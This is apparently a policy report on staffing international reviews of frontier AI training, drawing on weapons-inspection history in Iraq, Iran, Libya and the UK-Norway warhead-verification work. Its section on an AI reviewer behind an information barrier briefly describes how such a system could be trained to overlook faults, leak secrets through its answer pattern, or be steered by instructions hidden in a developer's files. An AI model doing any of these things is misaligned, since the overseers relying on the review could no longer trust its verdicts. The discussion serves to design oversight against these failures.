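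Governments were now less involved in hiring. In October 2002 a British minister told Parliament that, as far as the government knew, seven Britons worked full time for UNMOVIC. He could not list their qualifications because UNMOVIC did not have to disclose them, or even say whom it was hiring (Hansard 2002).

Critics thought the change sacrificed too much. About two thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had already left by April 2000, and the rest had to compete for the new posts. The Arms Control Association worried about the loss of institutional memory, and noted that negotiators had removed a clause from the resolution expressly allowing UNMOVIC to hire former UNSCOM inspectors. In an opening statement at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing in 2000, a speaker complained that the United States had agreed to "water down the inspection regime" without getting Iraq's cooperation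 in return. By contrast, the Acronym Institute wanted a permanent inspectorate, arguing that inspectors whom governments lend for each crisis arrive with uneven training and no experience of working together.

### The inspections of 2002 and 2003

UNMOVIC was seriously tested only between November 2002 and March 2003, when Iraq readmitted inspectors under threat of an American invasion. It had about 100 inspectors, compared with 70 to 80 for UNSCOM, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *WMD in Iraq*. *Iraq*, a research report for the US Congress, concludes that after 16 weeks the inspectors had found some undeclared activity, but not enough to persuade most of the Security Council that war was necessary. The American-led search after the invasion did not find stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons either.

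The IAEA worked alongside UNMOVIC with teams that averaged 14 people. The IAEA reported that they carried out 237 inspections at about 148 locations and entered more than 1,600 buildings. Kelley says they thoroughly documented that Iraq no longer had any nuclear program. Part of the proof came from the files of Iraqi trading companies that the IAEA raided in early 2003. UNMOVIC's missile, chemical and biological sections declined to join those raids, for reasons Kelley does not give, and so missed a chance to use a method that had produced the best evidence in 1991.

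This record counts against the critics' worst fears. Inspectors on UN contracts covered the country quickly and did not endorse the claims of the two governments that had pressed hardest for inspections. But they had an easier job than the experts of 1991, who had to recognize an unfamiliar program from fragments while Iraq lied about it. By the time the later inspectors arrived, the nuclear program had been over for a decade, Iraq was cooperating in the hope of avoiding an invasion, and they could consult what UNSCOM and the Action Team had learned.

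The comparison between employed and lent staff was also imperfect, because the IAEA's team still had a deputy leader on loan from an American laboratory. According to the IAEA, the team's three dozen members in November 2002 came from 13 countries, including the United States, Britain, Russia, China, India, Egypt and South Africa. The team nevertheless contradicted Washington's case for war. A lent expert can evidently report honestly against his own government's claims, at least when colleagues from a dozen other countries have seen the same evidence.

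This points toward a mixed arrangement for AI reviews, with permanent staff paid by the review body and a few closely supervised experts lent by governments. The review body can fairly easily reduce the danger of hidden equipment by letting only permanent staff install or maintain equipment. Debriefing is much harder to prevent. UNMOVIC's rules could forbid it, but nobody can monitor a former reviewer's conversations with his government.

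### Who was allowed to see bomb designs

The inspectors also had to keep weapon designs from spreading. The IAEA's inspectors usually include citizens of more than 100 states without nuclear weapons, and the agency does not give its employees security clearances. If all of them could read a bomb design, it might help another state build a bomb. The IAEA usually restricted such material to people or governments that already had the knowledge, but it applied this rule differently in each country.

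In Iraq, the clearest restriction on access to weapons information applied to governments. Iraq's final nuclear declaration ran to hundreds of pages, and the Action Team considered several sections too dangerous to publish. It gave the full document only to the five permanent members of the Security Council, the same five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes as nuclear-armed. Kelley describes no formal rule that barred inspectors from other countries from seeing Iraqi designs, though most of the people competent to judge them came from nuclear-armed states.

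The restriction did not prevent a leak. After the 2003 invasion, an American army office put unredacted parts of a 1996 draft of the declaration on a public website. The IAEA's Iraq office noticed that they contained sensitive information on bomb design and asked the United States to take them down. Nobody knows how many people had copied them by then. The United States was fully entitled to the document, so no check on inspectors' nationality could have prevented the leak.

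South Africa announced in 1993 that it had secretly built and dismantled nuclear weapons, and invited the IAEA to confirm it. By then Kelley was the only weapons engineer with a security clearance on the IAEA's payroll, and he investigated the weapons claim in about 30 working days on site. Dimitri Perricos, the Greek official who led the team, gave a different account in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a set of interviews by PNNL, an American national laboratory. He recalled that the South Africans did not want weapons experts to see the design. They let him examine the records with one colleague, whom he first describes as someone from a nuclear-armed state. But the records were in Afrikaans, so he took a Norwegian who had lived in a Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The two spent about four days in a vault matching numbered bomb parts to the files, with permission from the IAEA's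 head, Hans Blix.

The accounts are compatible if they describe different tasks. Checking that every listed part is present takes patience and the ability to read the language, while judging whether the program had really ended requires an understanding of weapons. South Africa's choice of reader also shows that a host may prefer someone who can't make full use of what he reads.

Secrecy had drawbacks there too. The inspectors burned the program's papers in the desert, and Perricos's notes went into a safe in Vienna. Kelley reports that in the late 1990s the IAEA lost its files on the day-to-day inspections, and that it shredded some of them when they turned up in 2008.

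The nationality rule was clearest in Libya, which gave up its nuclear program in 2003. Libya had obtained bomb drawings and instructions from Pakistan. IAEA members agreed that two inspectors with security clearances, from two nuclear-armed states, would handle the weapons question. The two inspectors read the documents and then searched Libya for the means to build the device, while the IAEA's own staff dealt with uranium and centrifuges.

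Restricting a design in this way works because the people allowed to read it gain almost nothing. An American or British weapons designer could have learned little from the drawings that his country had not known for decades. Training details are different because the leading AI powers keep theirs secret from each other and are still improving them. The rule would suit a review of a frontier run in a third country well behind the leaders, where an American and a Chinese reviewer could read the code and learn little of value. At a leading American laboratory, a Chinese reviewer would have the skill to understand the code, and his government could still learn from it, unlike the governments of those who read the Libyan drawings.

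## The IAEA in Iran: refusing inspectors by nationality

Unlike Iraq after 1991, states under ordinary IAEA inspection can refuse any inspector, and Iran has done so repeatedly since 2007. Many of its refusals have been based on nationality, and those in 2023 removed some of the inspectors who best understood Iran's most sensitive plants. Treaties on chemical weapons and nuclear tests also automatically bar citizens of the accusing state and the inspected state from the inspection team.

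### How the IAEA appoints an inspector

States that join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons sign a safeguards agreement, under which the IAEA checks that they are not diverting nuclear material to bombs. The IAEA's model for these agreements, INFCIRC/153, sets out the procedure for appointing inspectors in paragraphs 9 and 85. The director general sends the state the name, qualifications, nationality and grade of each official he proposes. The state has 30 days to answer. If it accepts, the director general may designate the official as an inspector for that country, eligible for later visits.

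The state can object without giving a reason, and the IAEA must then propose someone else. The state can also object to an inspector it accepted years ago, in which case the director general must immediately withdraw the designation.

The only check on this right is the Board of Governors, the 35 states that supervise the IAEA. If a state's repeated refusals would impede inspections, the director general can refer the matter to the Board for "appropriate action". The agreement does not define how many refusals count as repeated or what action would be appropriate. An IAEA document from 1961, before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, already contained nearly the same procedure.

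The model agreement also protects secrets in ways unrelated to nationality. The IAEA may not pass what it learns to any state, except for details necessary for its work, which it may give to the Board and to the staff who need them. If a state considers a plant's design particularly sensitive, the IAEA must be willing to study the documents on the state's premises instead of taking them to Vienna.

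### Iran's refusals and the 2015 deal

In January 2007, Iran turned down 38 inspectors, a month after the Security Council first imposed sanctions on its nuclear program. The IAEA replied that it still had enough inspectors to do the work. In June 2010, Iran barred two more, accusing them of reporting falsely on its nuclear activities, and the IAEA stood by them. A right to refuse individual inspectors therefore also lets a state punish them for what they write.

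Iran has also long objected to inspectors of some nationalities. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its nuclear program, said in May 2025 that Iran had "always tried not to accept inspectors" from countries that had been hostile to it, according to Iran Daily's *Iran may allow US inspectors of IAEA if deal reached*.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers put a version of this preference in writing. Iran agreed to let the IAEA increase its list of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150, and promised to "generally allow" inspectors from countries that had diplomatic relations with Iran. The promise did not cover Americans or Canadians, because the United States and Iran had broken off relations in 1980 and Canada had cut its ties in 2012.

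Under the clause, Iran would normally accept inspectors of certain nationalities and could refuse the rest, but no nationality was banned. The United States signed the deal anyway, which suggests that a leading power will accept the exclusion of its own citizens if it trusts the inspectorate and gets enough in return. American expertise could still reach the inspectors, since the Los Alamos weapons laboratory has trained IAEA inspectors to measure nuclear material since 1980.

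Iranian politicians still found it useful to attack American inspectors, even though none were coming. Two years after the deal, the Trump administration was pressing for inspections of Iranian military sites. According to the Middle East Institute, Ali Akbar Velayati, a former foreign minister, replied that American inspectors "would not dare to come to Iran". He ruled out access to the military sites for inspectors of any nationality.

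### The withdrawals of September 2023

On September 16, 2023, Iran withdrew its approval of several experienced inspectors. It had removed another shortly before. In the *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023) wrote that these inspectors had unique knowledge of enrichment technology and had done essential work at Iran's enrichment plants. He estimated that Iran had removed about a third of the most experienced inspectors designated for the country. He condemned the decision but conceded that the safeguards agreement formally permitted it.

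The IAEA did not name the inspectors or their countries. An anonymous diplomat in Vienna said that Iran had removed all the French and German members of the team, which already had no Americans or Britons (Dawn, 2023). Iran's own explanation fits this account. Its foreign ministry called the move retaliation for "political abuses" by the United States, France, Germany and Britain, according to *IAEA blasts Iran over latest inspector exclusion* (Al-Monitor, 2023).

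France, Germany and Britain all had diplomatic relations with Iran, so the 2015 clause should have covered their citizens. But the word "generally" allowed exceptions, and by 2023 the deal was badly weakened, because the United States had left it in 2018 and Iran had responded by breaching more and more of the deal's limits.

Grossi called the withdrawals unprecedented, although Iran had refused far more people in 2007. The difference was that this time Iran removed a third of the group the IAEA relied on most, even though those several people would be a small share of a list as long as the one planned in 2015. Grossi had an interest in stressing the damage, and he would not give the size of the group. The loss of skill is still plausible, because few countries have an enrichment industry. Britain and Germany are partners in Urenco, whose specialists were so valuable in Iraq, and France also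 enriches uranium commercially. The countries with the most relevant experience were also among those pressing Iran hardest over its program.

The inspections continued with the remaining staff. Two months later, Grossi called the decision a "very serious blow", according to Reuters' *Iran's barring of inspectors is serious blow to IAEA's work, Grossi says* (2023). Newsday reported him as saying that inspectors with the necessary experience and skill take a long time to prepare. The duty to propose an alternative therefore gave the IAEA a replacement inspector, but not necessarily one with the same expertise in centrifuges.

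In June 2024, almost nine months after the withdrawals, the Board called on Iran to reverse them (IAEA, 2024). Such a resolution adds political pressure but cannot restore inspectors to the list, because paragraph 85 still requires the state's acceptance.

### Leaks, air strikes and American inspectors

In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment plants. Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, asked how anyone could expect Iran to guarantee inspectors' safety at sites attacked a few days earlier, according to Africanews' *Iran says IAEA inspectors cannot visit its bombed nuclear sites* (2025). Iranian officials also accused the IAEA of passing information to Israel. No public evidence proves the charge, but a state might believe it because American intelligence had used UNSCOM's inspections in Iraq for its own purposes. That summer Iran adopted a law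 that suspended inspections and reduced cooperation with the IAEA.

The IAEA's confidential reports leak, but inspectors are not the obvious source. On November 13, 2026, the IAEA sent its member states a confidential report on Iran, and Reuters and the Associated Press saw it the same day. Many governments had the document, and any of them could have shared it. The United States receives such reports as an IAEA member, so excluding Americans from the inspection team doesn't keep its findings from Washington. The MIRI draft treaty would have a similar effect, because it provides for routine reports to both governments.

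Access improved for a while. In November 2025 Grossi told the Board that inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the attacks had not damaged (IAEA, 2025). A second American and Israeli war with Iran began on February 28, 2026. In June the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that gave the two countries 60 days to negotiate a final deal. It provided for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision (KBC, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors will visit Iran sites*).

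The two governments disagreed at once about what this meant. On June 19 Baghaei denied that Iran had invited any IAEA inspectors to its nuclear facilities, according to Iran Watch's *No plans for IAEA inspections of Iran's nuclear facilities* (2026). Five days later President Trump said that American inspectors would join the IAEA's missions in Iran, according to *Trump says US inspectors to join IAEA in Iran uranium inspections* (Güngör, 2026). Eslami had said in 2025 that Iran would reconsider its position on American inspectors if it reached a deal that met its demands, but that was before the bombing. Regardless of Trump's announcement, the safeguards agreement allowed an American to join a team only if the IAEA proposed the inspector and Iran consented.

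There was a practical case for American help. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that Iran might have moved centrifuges to a site unknown to the IAEA. Experts told Defense One that the IAEA had the skill to make inspections work again only if American nuclear security professionals took part (*If Iran accepts new inspections, can the US even make them work?*, 2026). Some of these professionals could help from outside Iran by training inspectors or analyzing data.

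The same article shows that a government can influence an inspectorate through funding even when the inspected state refuses its citizens as inspectors. In June 2026 the IAEA was owed €250 million in overdue contributions and risked missing its payroll. One of the experts thought the United States was probably a main cause of the shortfall, and the State Department had pressed the IAEA that March to re-examine what it paid inspectors and other staff.

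By late 2026 the question of American inspectors mattered little in practice. Iran told the IAEA that talks on inspections could not continue while the American president was threatening more attacks, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption amounted to blaming the victim, the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Iran had still not readmitted inspectors to any of the bombed sites. It had also kept them out of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that it had declared in 2025, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Inspectors had recently visited only the Bushehr power plant, and Grossi was proposing a step-by-step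 return, Süddeutsche Zeitung reported in *Iran gegen Wiederaufnahme von Inspektionen*.

### Fixed exclusions in two other treaties

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member that suspects another of cheating to request a challenge inspection, which the OPCW can launch within 12 hours of notification (Wasil, 2024, *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*). The convention's verification annex bars citizens of the requesting and inspected states from the team. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the same rule for its on-site inspections, in which up to 40 inspectors may search an area for signs of a secret explosion.

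The likely reasons are that an accuser's citizens may want to find a violation or collect intelligence during the inspection, and the inspected state's citizens may want to find nothing. Under both treaties, the accusing state may still ask to send an observer, who watches the inspection without belonging to the team, but the inspected state can refuse the observer.

Besides the fixed exclusion, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can reject individual inspectors, but under stricter conditions than IAEA members. The OPCW sends each member a list of inspectors, and anyone the state doesn't reject in writing within 30 days counts as accepted. A later objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the OPCW announces an inspection, the state can't remove anyone from that team. Iran could have rejected the French and German inspectors under these rules too, but the rejection could not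 have taken effect on the day it was announced or in the middle of an inspection.

Neither exclusion has been tested in a real dispute, because no state has ever requested a challenge inspection and the test-ban treaty has not entered into force. Governments have accepted the rule, but nobody knows whether a team without the accusing state's experts would find what that state suspected.

### What the two rules would do to an AI review

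Suppose an AI review body had 100 reviewers, and only ten had worked on a frontier training run. Under the IAEA's rule, a host state could refuse those ten and accept the other 90. The body would have to propose alternatives from the remaining 90, so the review would have no one with direct experience of the work. The host could plausibly explain each refusal as a security precaution.

A host could also refuse reviewers from the rival power's allies, as Iran apparently did with French and German inspectors. The Economist counted about 1,800 lead authors outside the two leading AI powers. If China refused reviewers from every American ally, only about 500 of them would be left.

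A fixed exclusion prevents this kind of selection. If China requested a review of an American training run, the rule would bar only American and Chinese citizens. Using first degrees as a proxy for citizenship, about 29 percent of the researchers in the Carnegie Endowment's data would remain eligible. They would include most of the third-country researchers working in the United States or China, provided that the treaty went by citizenship and ignored employers. The body would know years in advance whom it could send, and could recruit and train accordingly. The host could not drop a third-country reviewer for writing a critical report on an earlier run.

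The rule would exclude American and Chinese reviewers however honest they were, and they would make up perhaps seven or eight of the ten experienced reviewers in the example. American and Chinese engineers could train their replacements, as Los Alamos trains nuclear inspectors. But an engineer who explained how to recognize a fault in a frontier run might have to reveal an employer's methods, whereas methods for measuring uranium are not secret.

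The rule in the two treaties excludes citizens of whichever state files the request, so it would also need rewriting for routine approvals, in which no state has accused another. China could also ask a friendly government to file a request against an American laboratory, and Chinese reviewers would remain eligible unless the United States had already rejected them by name. A treaty could close this gap by treating the two leading AI powers as each other's accusers in every review. The diplomatic-relations test from the Iran deal would not help, because the United States and China have diplomatic relations.

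The IAEA Board's last resort is to report a state to the Security Council. This would be even weaker against the United States and China than it was against Iran, because both have a veto there. Wasil describes how Russia's support for Syria blocked tougher Security Council action over Syria's chemical weapons. An AI agreement would need a penalty that takes effect without a vote. An approval system already has one, since a host that refuses reviewers delays its own laboratory's training run. Iran faced no such delay, because its centrifuges could keep running while the Board debated.

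The penalty would work only if the treaty defined a qualified team. Otherwise the host could refuse the experts, admit less capable reviewers and still get its approval on time. Objections would also have to come well before a run began, since a 30-day wait would take up a third of a three-month run. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, warns in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that some dangerous changes in AI might take only hours, though he says nobody knows yet.

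Brundage thinks an international review body would need both expertise and a highly international staff that all sides regard as neutral. An unlimited right to refuse inspectors can damage both, as it did in Iran. The OPCW's timing rules would limit the harm with little disadvantage to the host, which could still reject reviewers it distrusted if it did so in advance. A treaty could also cap refusals, for example at three per state each year. The host would then have to choose between excluding the reviewers it suspected of spying and excluding those most likely to find faults.

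## Norway and Britain: checking warheads without learning their design

A host state has less reason to refuse inspectors who never see its secrets. In 2007 Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began to work out how Norwegians could confirm that Britain had dismantled a warhead without learning its design. Their project, the UK–Norway Initiative, produced a measuring device that shows only a green or a red light, and three exercises in which experts from the two countries played hosts and inspectors. Nobody dismantled a real warhead, but the exercises give practical evidence of how much inspectors can check without learning a host's secrets, a question any neutral review team would face.

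### A legal duty not to learn

The fullest account of the early work is the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a paper the two governments submitted to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Norway's radiation protection authority, the British defense ministry and VERTIC, a non-governmental organization specializing in verification, began the exchange in late 2006. Four Norwegian laboratories took part, along with the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), which makes Britain's warheads. No nuclear-armed state had previously worked with a state without nuclear weapons on how to check warheads without revealing their design.

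Article VI of the treaty obliges all members, with or without nuclear weapons, to pursue disarmament under international control. But Article I forbids nuclear-armed states to help others make nuclear weapons, and Article II forbids the others to seek or receive such help. A British official who showed a Norwegian inspector a warhead's design could therefore put both countries in breach. In Iraq and Libya, the international inspectorate dealt with this problem by largely reserving bomb designs for staff from nuclear-armed states. Norway and Britain looked for a way to let inspectors from other states help check warheads without seeing the designs.

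In most inspections, only the host has a duty to protect its secrets, but in this case the inspectors had that duty too. An AI treaty could copy this by forbidding the reviewers' governments to seek training details from them. A debriefing like the ones American inspectors gave after visiting Iraq would then break the treaty, though other states would still struggle to detect it.

### How the information barrier works

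An information barrier measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer. In the British-Norwegian version, the host brings out a sealed container that supposedly holds a warhead's plutonium. Plutonium gives off gamma rays, and each of its isotopes (variants of the element with different masses) emits them at its own set of energies. A germanium detector beside the container picks up some of the rays, and an electronic unit counts how many arrive at each energy. The standard way to turn such counts into amounts is:

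amount of isotope = counts ÷ (decay rate × share of decays that emit the ray × share of those rays that the detector registers)

The first two terms in the brackets are published constants. The third depends on the container and the plutonium itself. Rays of nearly equal energy are lost in about the same proportion on the way out, so this term mostly cancels when a program divides one isotope's amount by another's.

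*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes the later device, which compares the amounts of plutonium-239 and plutonium-240. Fuel that stays longer in a reactor builds up more plutonium-240, which makes the plutonium less suitable for bombs. A high ratio of 239 to 240 therefore suggests that the material was made for weapons. The device shows a pass if the ratio exceeds a threshold that both sides have agreed on, and a fail if it does not. In the first prototypes, a green light meant a pass and a red light meant a fail, and the device deleted all its data as soon as it had shown the result.

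If the threshold is 10, ratios of 11 and 20 produce the same green light, and the inspector learns neither the exact mixture nor the weight or shape of the core. The threshold has to stay fixed, because inspectors who could reset it between measurements could halve the range of possible ratios each time. Ten measurements could then narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original size.

An earlier American design (MacArthur 2001) tested four properties: whether plutonium was present, its isotope ratio, its mass and whether it was metal. Each additional test gives the inspector more evidence, but requires a declaration from the host to check. The UK-Norway Initiative could not add a test of mass, for example, unless the host first gave some indication of the mass.

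### Who trusts the box

Inspectors can't rely on a green light if the host might have rigged the device to show green every time. The host, in turn, fears that the inspectors have hidden a recorder in it. Norway and Britain therefore designed the device together, and each built a prototype. They used ordinary commercial parts in replaceable modules, so that inspectors could ask for a substitute module before a measurement and take the original away to examine it.

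The software came in two versions that performed the same calculation, and the partners wanted to find out which one an inspector could check more easily. One was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily but which a separate program must translate for the machine. The other was in assembly code, which is harder to read but much closer to the machine's own instructions. As *Investigating the method of UK* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) notes, the partners also published the method, so outsiders can look for faults in it without seeing any secret measurement.

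After a measurement, inspectors could examine every module except the data processor, presumably because it had handled the secret readings. This left a gap, since the data processor was also the module most worth rigging. The players in the 2009 exercise did not try to close the gap and assumed that the host's equipment had passed its checks.

The first prototypes could recognize only radioactive cobalt, which stood in for plutonium. In the autumn of 2012, the partners measured real plutonium samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland. They improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples. The contents of those samples were already known, so the partners could estimate how often the device gave a wrong answer. The UK-Norway Initiative still called it a research tool and warned that using it in a real inspection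 would be difficult. Norwegian researchers later tried the method on spent reactor fuel, as Syed, Husviet and colleagues report in *Testing And Verifying Information Barrier Methodology On Spent Fuel Assemblies*. Spent fuel is civilian material, so a state without nuclear weapons can practice on it.

### The exercises of 2008 and 2009

The exercises followed an invented treaty between Torland, a nuclear-armed kingdom, and Luvania, a republic without nuclear weapons. Torland had promised to dismantle its last ten Odin bombs and invited Luvania to verify the dismantling of one. According to Hoibraten (2011), the partners chose a single warhead because they considered it the easiest task.

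The countries swapped roles for the first two exercises, a preparatory visit in December 2008 and the inspection itself in June 2009. Norwegians played the hosts at a mock weapons laboratory in Norway, and Britons played the inspectors. This let each side see the problem from the other's position and reduced the risk that Norwegians would learn something about British bombs.

Each morning in June 2009, the teams agreed on the day's work in an office outside the secure area. Before going in, the inspectors handed over their phones and watches and walked through a metal detector. Torland's staff covered sensitive objects, escorted the inspectors, took the measurements while the inspectors watched, and read the inspectors' notes on the way out. The inspectors had the rooms swept for radiation and sealed, and put glue mixed with glitter on each seal. They photographed the glitter's random pattern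 and compared it with later photographs, so that Torland could not replace a seal unnoticed.

The information barrier confirmed the declared material all four times it was used. The inspectors reported "a high degree of confidence" that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and the hosts were satisfied that no secrets had leaked. But some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal. The hosts had also covered tools they needed for the dismantling, and the covers could have hidden a container for smuggling material out. At times the hosts let the inspectors outnumber them, so the inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised.

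None of the checks could prove that the object was an Odin bomb in the first place. The partners call this the initialization problem. Torland could have put plutonium in a dummy casing, kept the real bomb, and let the inspectors follow the dummy into storage. Radiation measurements alone would not solve the problem. According to a study by AWE, they may show that a package contains a warhead, but not that the warhead came from the stockpile a state has promised to reduce. The UK-Norway Initiative concluded that an unarmed state could help to track a weapon through dismantling, but that its role in identifying the weapon was unclear.

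### The Norwegians as inspectors

The Norwegians played the inspectors for the first time in December 2010, according to the UK-Norway Initiative's *The United Kingdom* (2012). British staff had fitted out a low-security building on an AWE site to resemble a weapons store for the exercise. The organizers told the hosts to put security first, respond to requests without volunteering anything, and act as if they had little experience of inspections. The Norwegian team included people who had inspected chemical weapons sites or civilian nuclear plants.

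Torland refused to provide maps, building plans or any details of the container's construction. Citing safety rules, it allowed only four inspectors at a time into the building, for 75 minutes on each of two visits, or at most ten inspector-hours in total. The inspectors had understood that the 75 minutes applied only to time in the room with the container, but the hosts counted all time in the building, and changing into protective clothing used up a good part of it.

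The teams found a partial answer to the problem of host-supplied equipment. Torland offered a batch of seals, and the inspectors randomly chose one set to take away and destroy in testing, and another to use. This works well if the host has rigged more than a few. Suppose it has rigged five seals out of 20, and the inspectors test ten. The chance that all ten are sound is C(15,10) ÷ C(20,10), where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. That is 3,003 ÷ 184,756, or 1.6 percent. If the host has rigged only one seal, the chance of missing it is 50 percent. The calculation also assumes that nobody swaps the seals afterwards, but in the exercise both teams lost sight of them at points between selection and use.

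The Norwegian inspectors completed their tasks in 2010 but had little confidence in the result. They could not identify the routes by which someone might remove material, or judge whether the seals would work on a container whose construction was secret. A British team had high confidence in its result in 2009, and the partners attribute much of the difference to the uncooperative host in 2010. That is plausible, but the Norwegians may also have had less relevant expertise. The UK-Norway Initiative noted how hard it was, particularly for a state without nuclear weapons, to inspect such an unfamiliar place. Three exercises are too few to separate the effect of a difficult host from that of less expert inspectors.

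Norway and Britain are also NATO allies, so they were only acting out hostility in the 2010 exercise. A real American or Chinese host would have stronger reasons to restrict access than the role-players did. Because Norway is in NATO, China might not accept it as neutral in an AI review. But the British participants said the Norwegians brought a fresh view and challenged some of their long-held opinions, so an outsider's unfamiliarity with the usual methods was sometimes useful.

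### Later work with Sweden and the United States

The two countries then tried to involve others. The United States and twelve states without nuclear weapons attended a workshop in London in December 2011. From 2013, students from countries including Egypt, Russia and South Africa took part in mock inspections in Norway. Reistad (2016), in *Disarmament Verification*, counted eight such exercises. He thought that most countries had relevant expertise, but that few laboratories worked on the problem.

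King's College London used the student exercises to study how inspectors come to believe a host. Its researchers distinguish confidence, which is a judgment based on evidence, from trust, which is a belief about the other side's motives. The UK-Norway Initiative warned that inspectors who get to know their hosts may confuse the two. This danger seems greater for reviewers who cannot follow the technical evidence, because they must rely mostly on the host's manner.

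In 2015 Britain, Norway, Sweden and the United States formed the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, according to Hiroshima for Peace. Two years later they held an exercise called LETTERPRESS at Honington, a British air force station that once housed nuclear weapons (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program*, 2017). The partners then divided their work between inspection strategies and technology. Carlson (2019) makes the general argument that states without nuclear weapons should be included because they can freely take part in the several areas of disarmament verification that involve no sensitive information.

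### Fixed and open questions in a training review

The plutonium check works because plutonium-240 will emit the same gamma rays in fifty years, and no host can invent a new isotope to evade detection. Reviews of AI training can't rely on such constancy because a developer can invent a new training method at any time.

Some questions in a training review are nearly as fixed as the one about plutonium. A program can calculate a cryptographic fingerprint of a file, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character. A neutral official could use the fingerprint to confirm that the training code on a developer's machines is the version the review body approved, without reading it. Nobody can take an equally exact fingerprint of a warhead. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using secure hardware to confirm that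 the model under test is the one the developer trained or released, and repeating part of the declared work in a data center that both sides trust to see whether it produces the declared result. But they doubt that existing AI chips could withstand tampering by a determined state.

Reviews of AI training also face a version of the initialization problem. Matching fingerprints prove that two files are identical, but not that the developer submitted its real plan. The developer could be running a different plan elsewhere, and reviewers could detect that only by counting its chips and checking how they are used.

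Other questions have no threshold that a detector could check. A reviewer may need to judge whether an unfamiliar routine will make a model better at deceiving its testers, or work out why the model's scores suddenly rose halfway through training. Some researchers therefore want to put a more capable reader behind the information barrier.

### An AI system behind the barrier

Scher and Thiergart propose that an AI system trusted by both sides could check complicated properties of secret material without revealing it, though this depends on favorable advances in AI. In the simplest arrangement, both powers would approve the system and a list of questions, then load the system in a data center that both had inspected. The developer would supply its code, data and test results. The system would read them, give one of a few agreed answers to each question, and erase everything else.

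Limiting the system to a short list of answers matters as much as the erasure. Amodei's $100 million secrets are a few lines of code. Three lines of 80 characters, at eight bits per character, contain 1,920 bits, so a system that can only answer yes or no would need 1,920 answers to secretly transmit them uncompressed. A long written report could hide the same message in its choice of words. But the review body can't learn what is wrong from a "no" alone. The system could explain the fault only to the developer, but then the other power would have to take the explanation on trust.

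The largest unsolved problem is who would build the system. The organizations best able to build it are the American and Chinese companies whose runs it would examine. The builder could train it to overlook certain faults, or to answer in a pattern that reveals a secret. Harack and colleagues devote an appendix, "Who watches the watchers?", to this kind of problem.

Joint design, the British and Norwegian solution, works badly for an AI model that reviews other models. Both countries could take a circuit board apart and check each component, but nobody can check billions of weights that way. Amodei's warning that developers cannot prove in advance what a model will do also applies to the reviewing model. The two powers could train it together, but each would see the code, data and settings behind a capable model, which are the kind of details the barrier is supposed to protect. They could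 instead start from a fully published model such as Switzerland's Apertus. That would expose nothing new, but a weaker model is less likely to recognize a new technique.

Each power could also supply its own system, and a run would go ahead only if both systems approved it. If each missed 20 percent of dangerous runs, and their errors were independent, both would miss only 4 percent. But if each also wrongly rejected 10 percent of safe runs, together they would reject 19 percent of them (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The errors would probably not be independent, since the two systems would have learned from much of the same text. Either power could also train its system to reject a competitor's runs, and someone would have to read the code to settle the dispute.

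Even a system built honestly might give wrong answers. The partners at Dounreay could test their device on samples whose contents others knew, but nobody has a standard collection of dangerous training runs. Neutral states could start by planting faults in the code of their own models, but only faults they already know about. A developer might also hide instructions in its files that steer the system toward a favorable answer. MIRI's *Summary*, a 2026 digest of Scher and Thiergart's report, still describes the science of testing AI models as at an early stage, with abilities advancing faster than evaluators can measure them.

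### The division of work

The table divides a review by what reviewers could settle with tools. The work in the middle column requires trained, careful staff, but few of them would need experience with a frontier training run.

| Material | What neutral staff could do with tools | What still needs an expert |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Confirm that the approved version is running | Recognize a new method and judge its risks |
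| Training data | Search for material on an agreed list | Judge what an unlisted mixture would teach the model |
| Compute estimate | Count chips and check usage records | Explain an unusual pattern of use |
| Changes during training | Confirm that each change is on the agreed list | Decide whether an unlisted change matters |
| Checkpoints and final model | Run agreed tests and record the scores | Find out why a score jumped, or whether the model was hiding an ability |

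Experts would also have to write the questions and choose the thresholds. American and Chinese engineers could do some of this before a review, without seeing a rival's code, so a host would have less reason to refuse them. But a test for a particular technique would reveal to the other side that the technique exists, as would a lesson in recognizing it. Experts would have to revise the questions often, whereas the plutonium threshold can stay the same for decades.

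Neutral staff could stop a run that failed an agreed test, but an expert would have to find the cause in the code and look for faults that no test covered.

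## Who reviews frontier models today

Several organizations already test frontier models, and in 2026 a few of their staff began working inside the companies that train them. A review body would probably try to hire these people first. Almost all of them work in Britain or the United States and mostly examine American models. No foreign reviewer is publicly known to have had similar access to a Chinese laboratory.

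### The UK AI Security Institute

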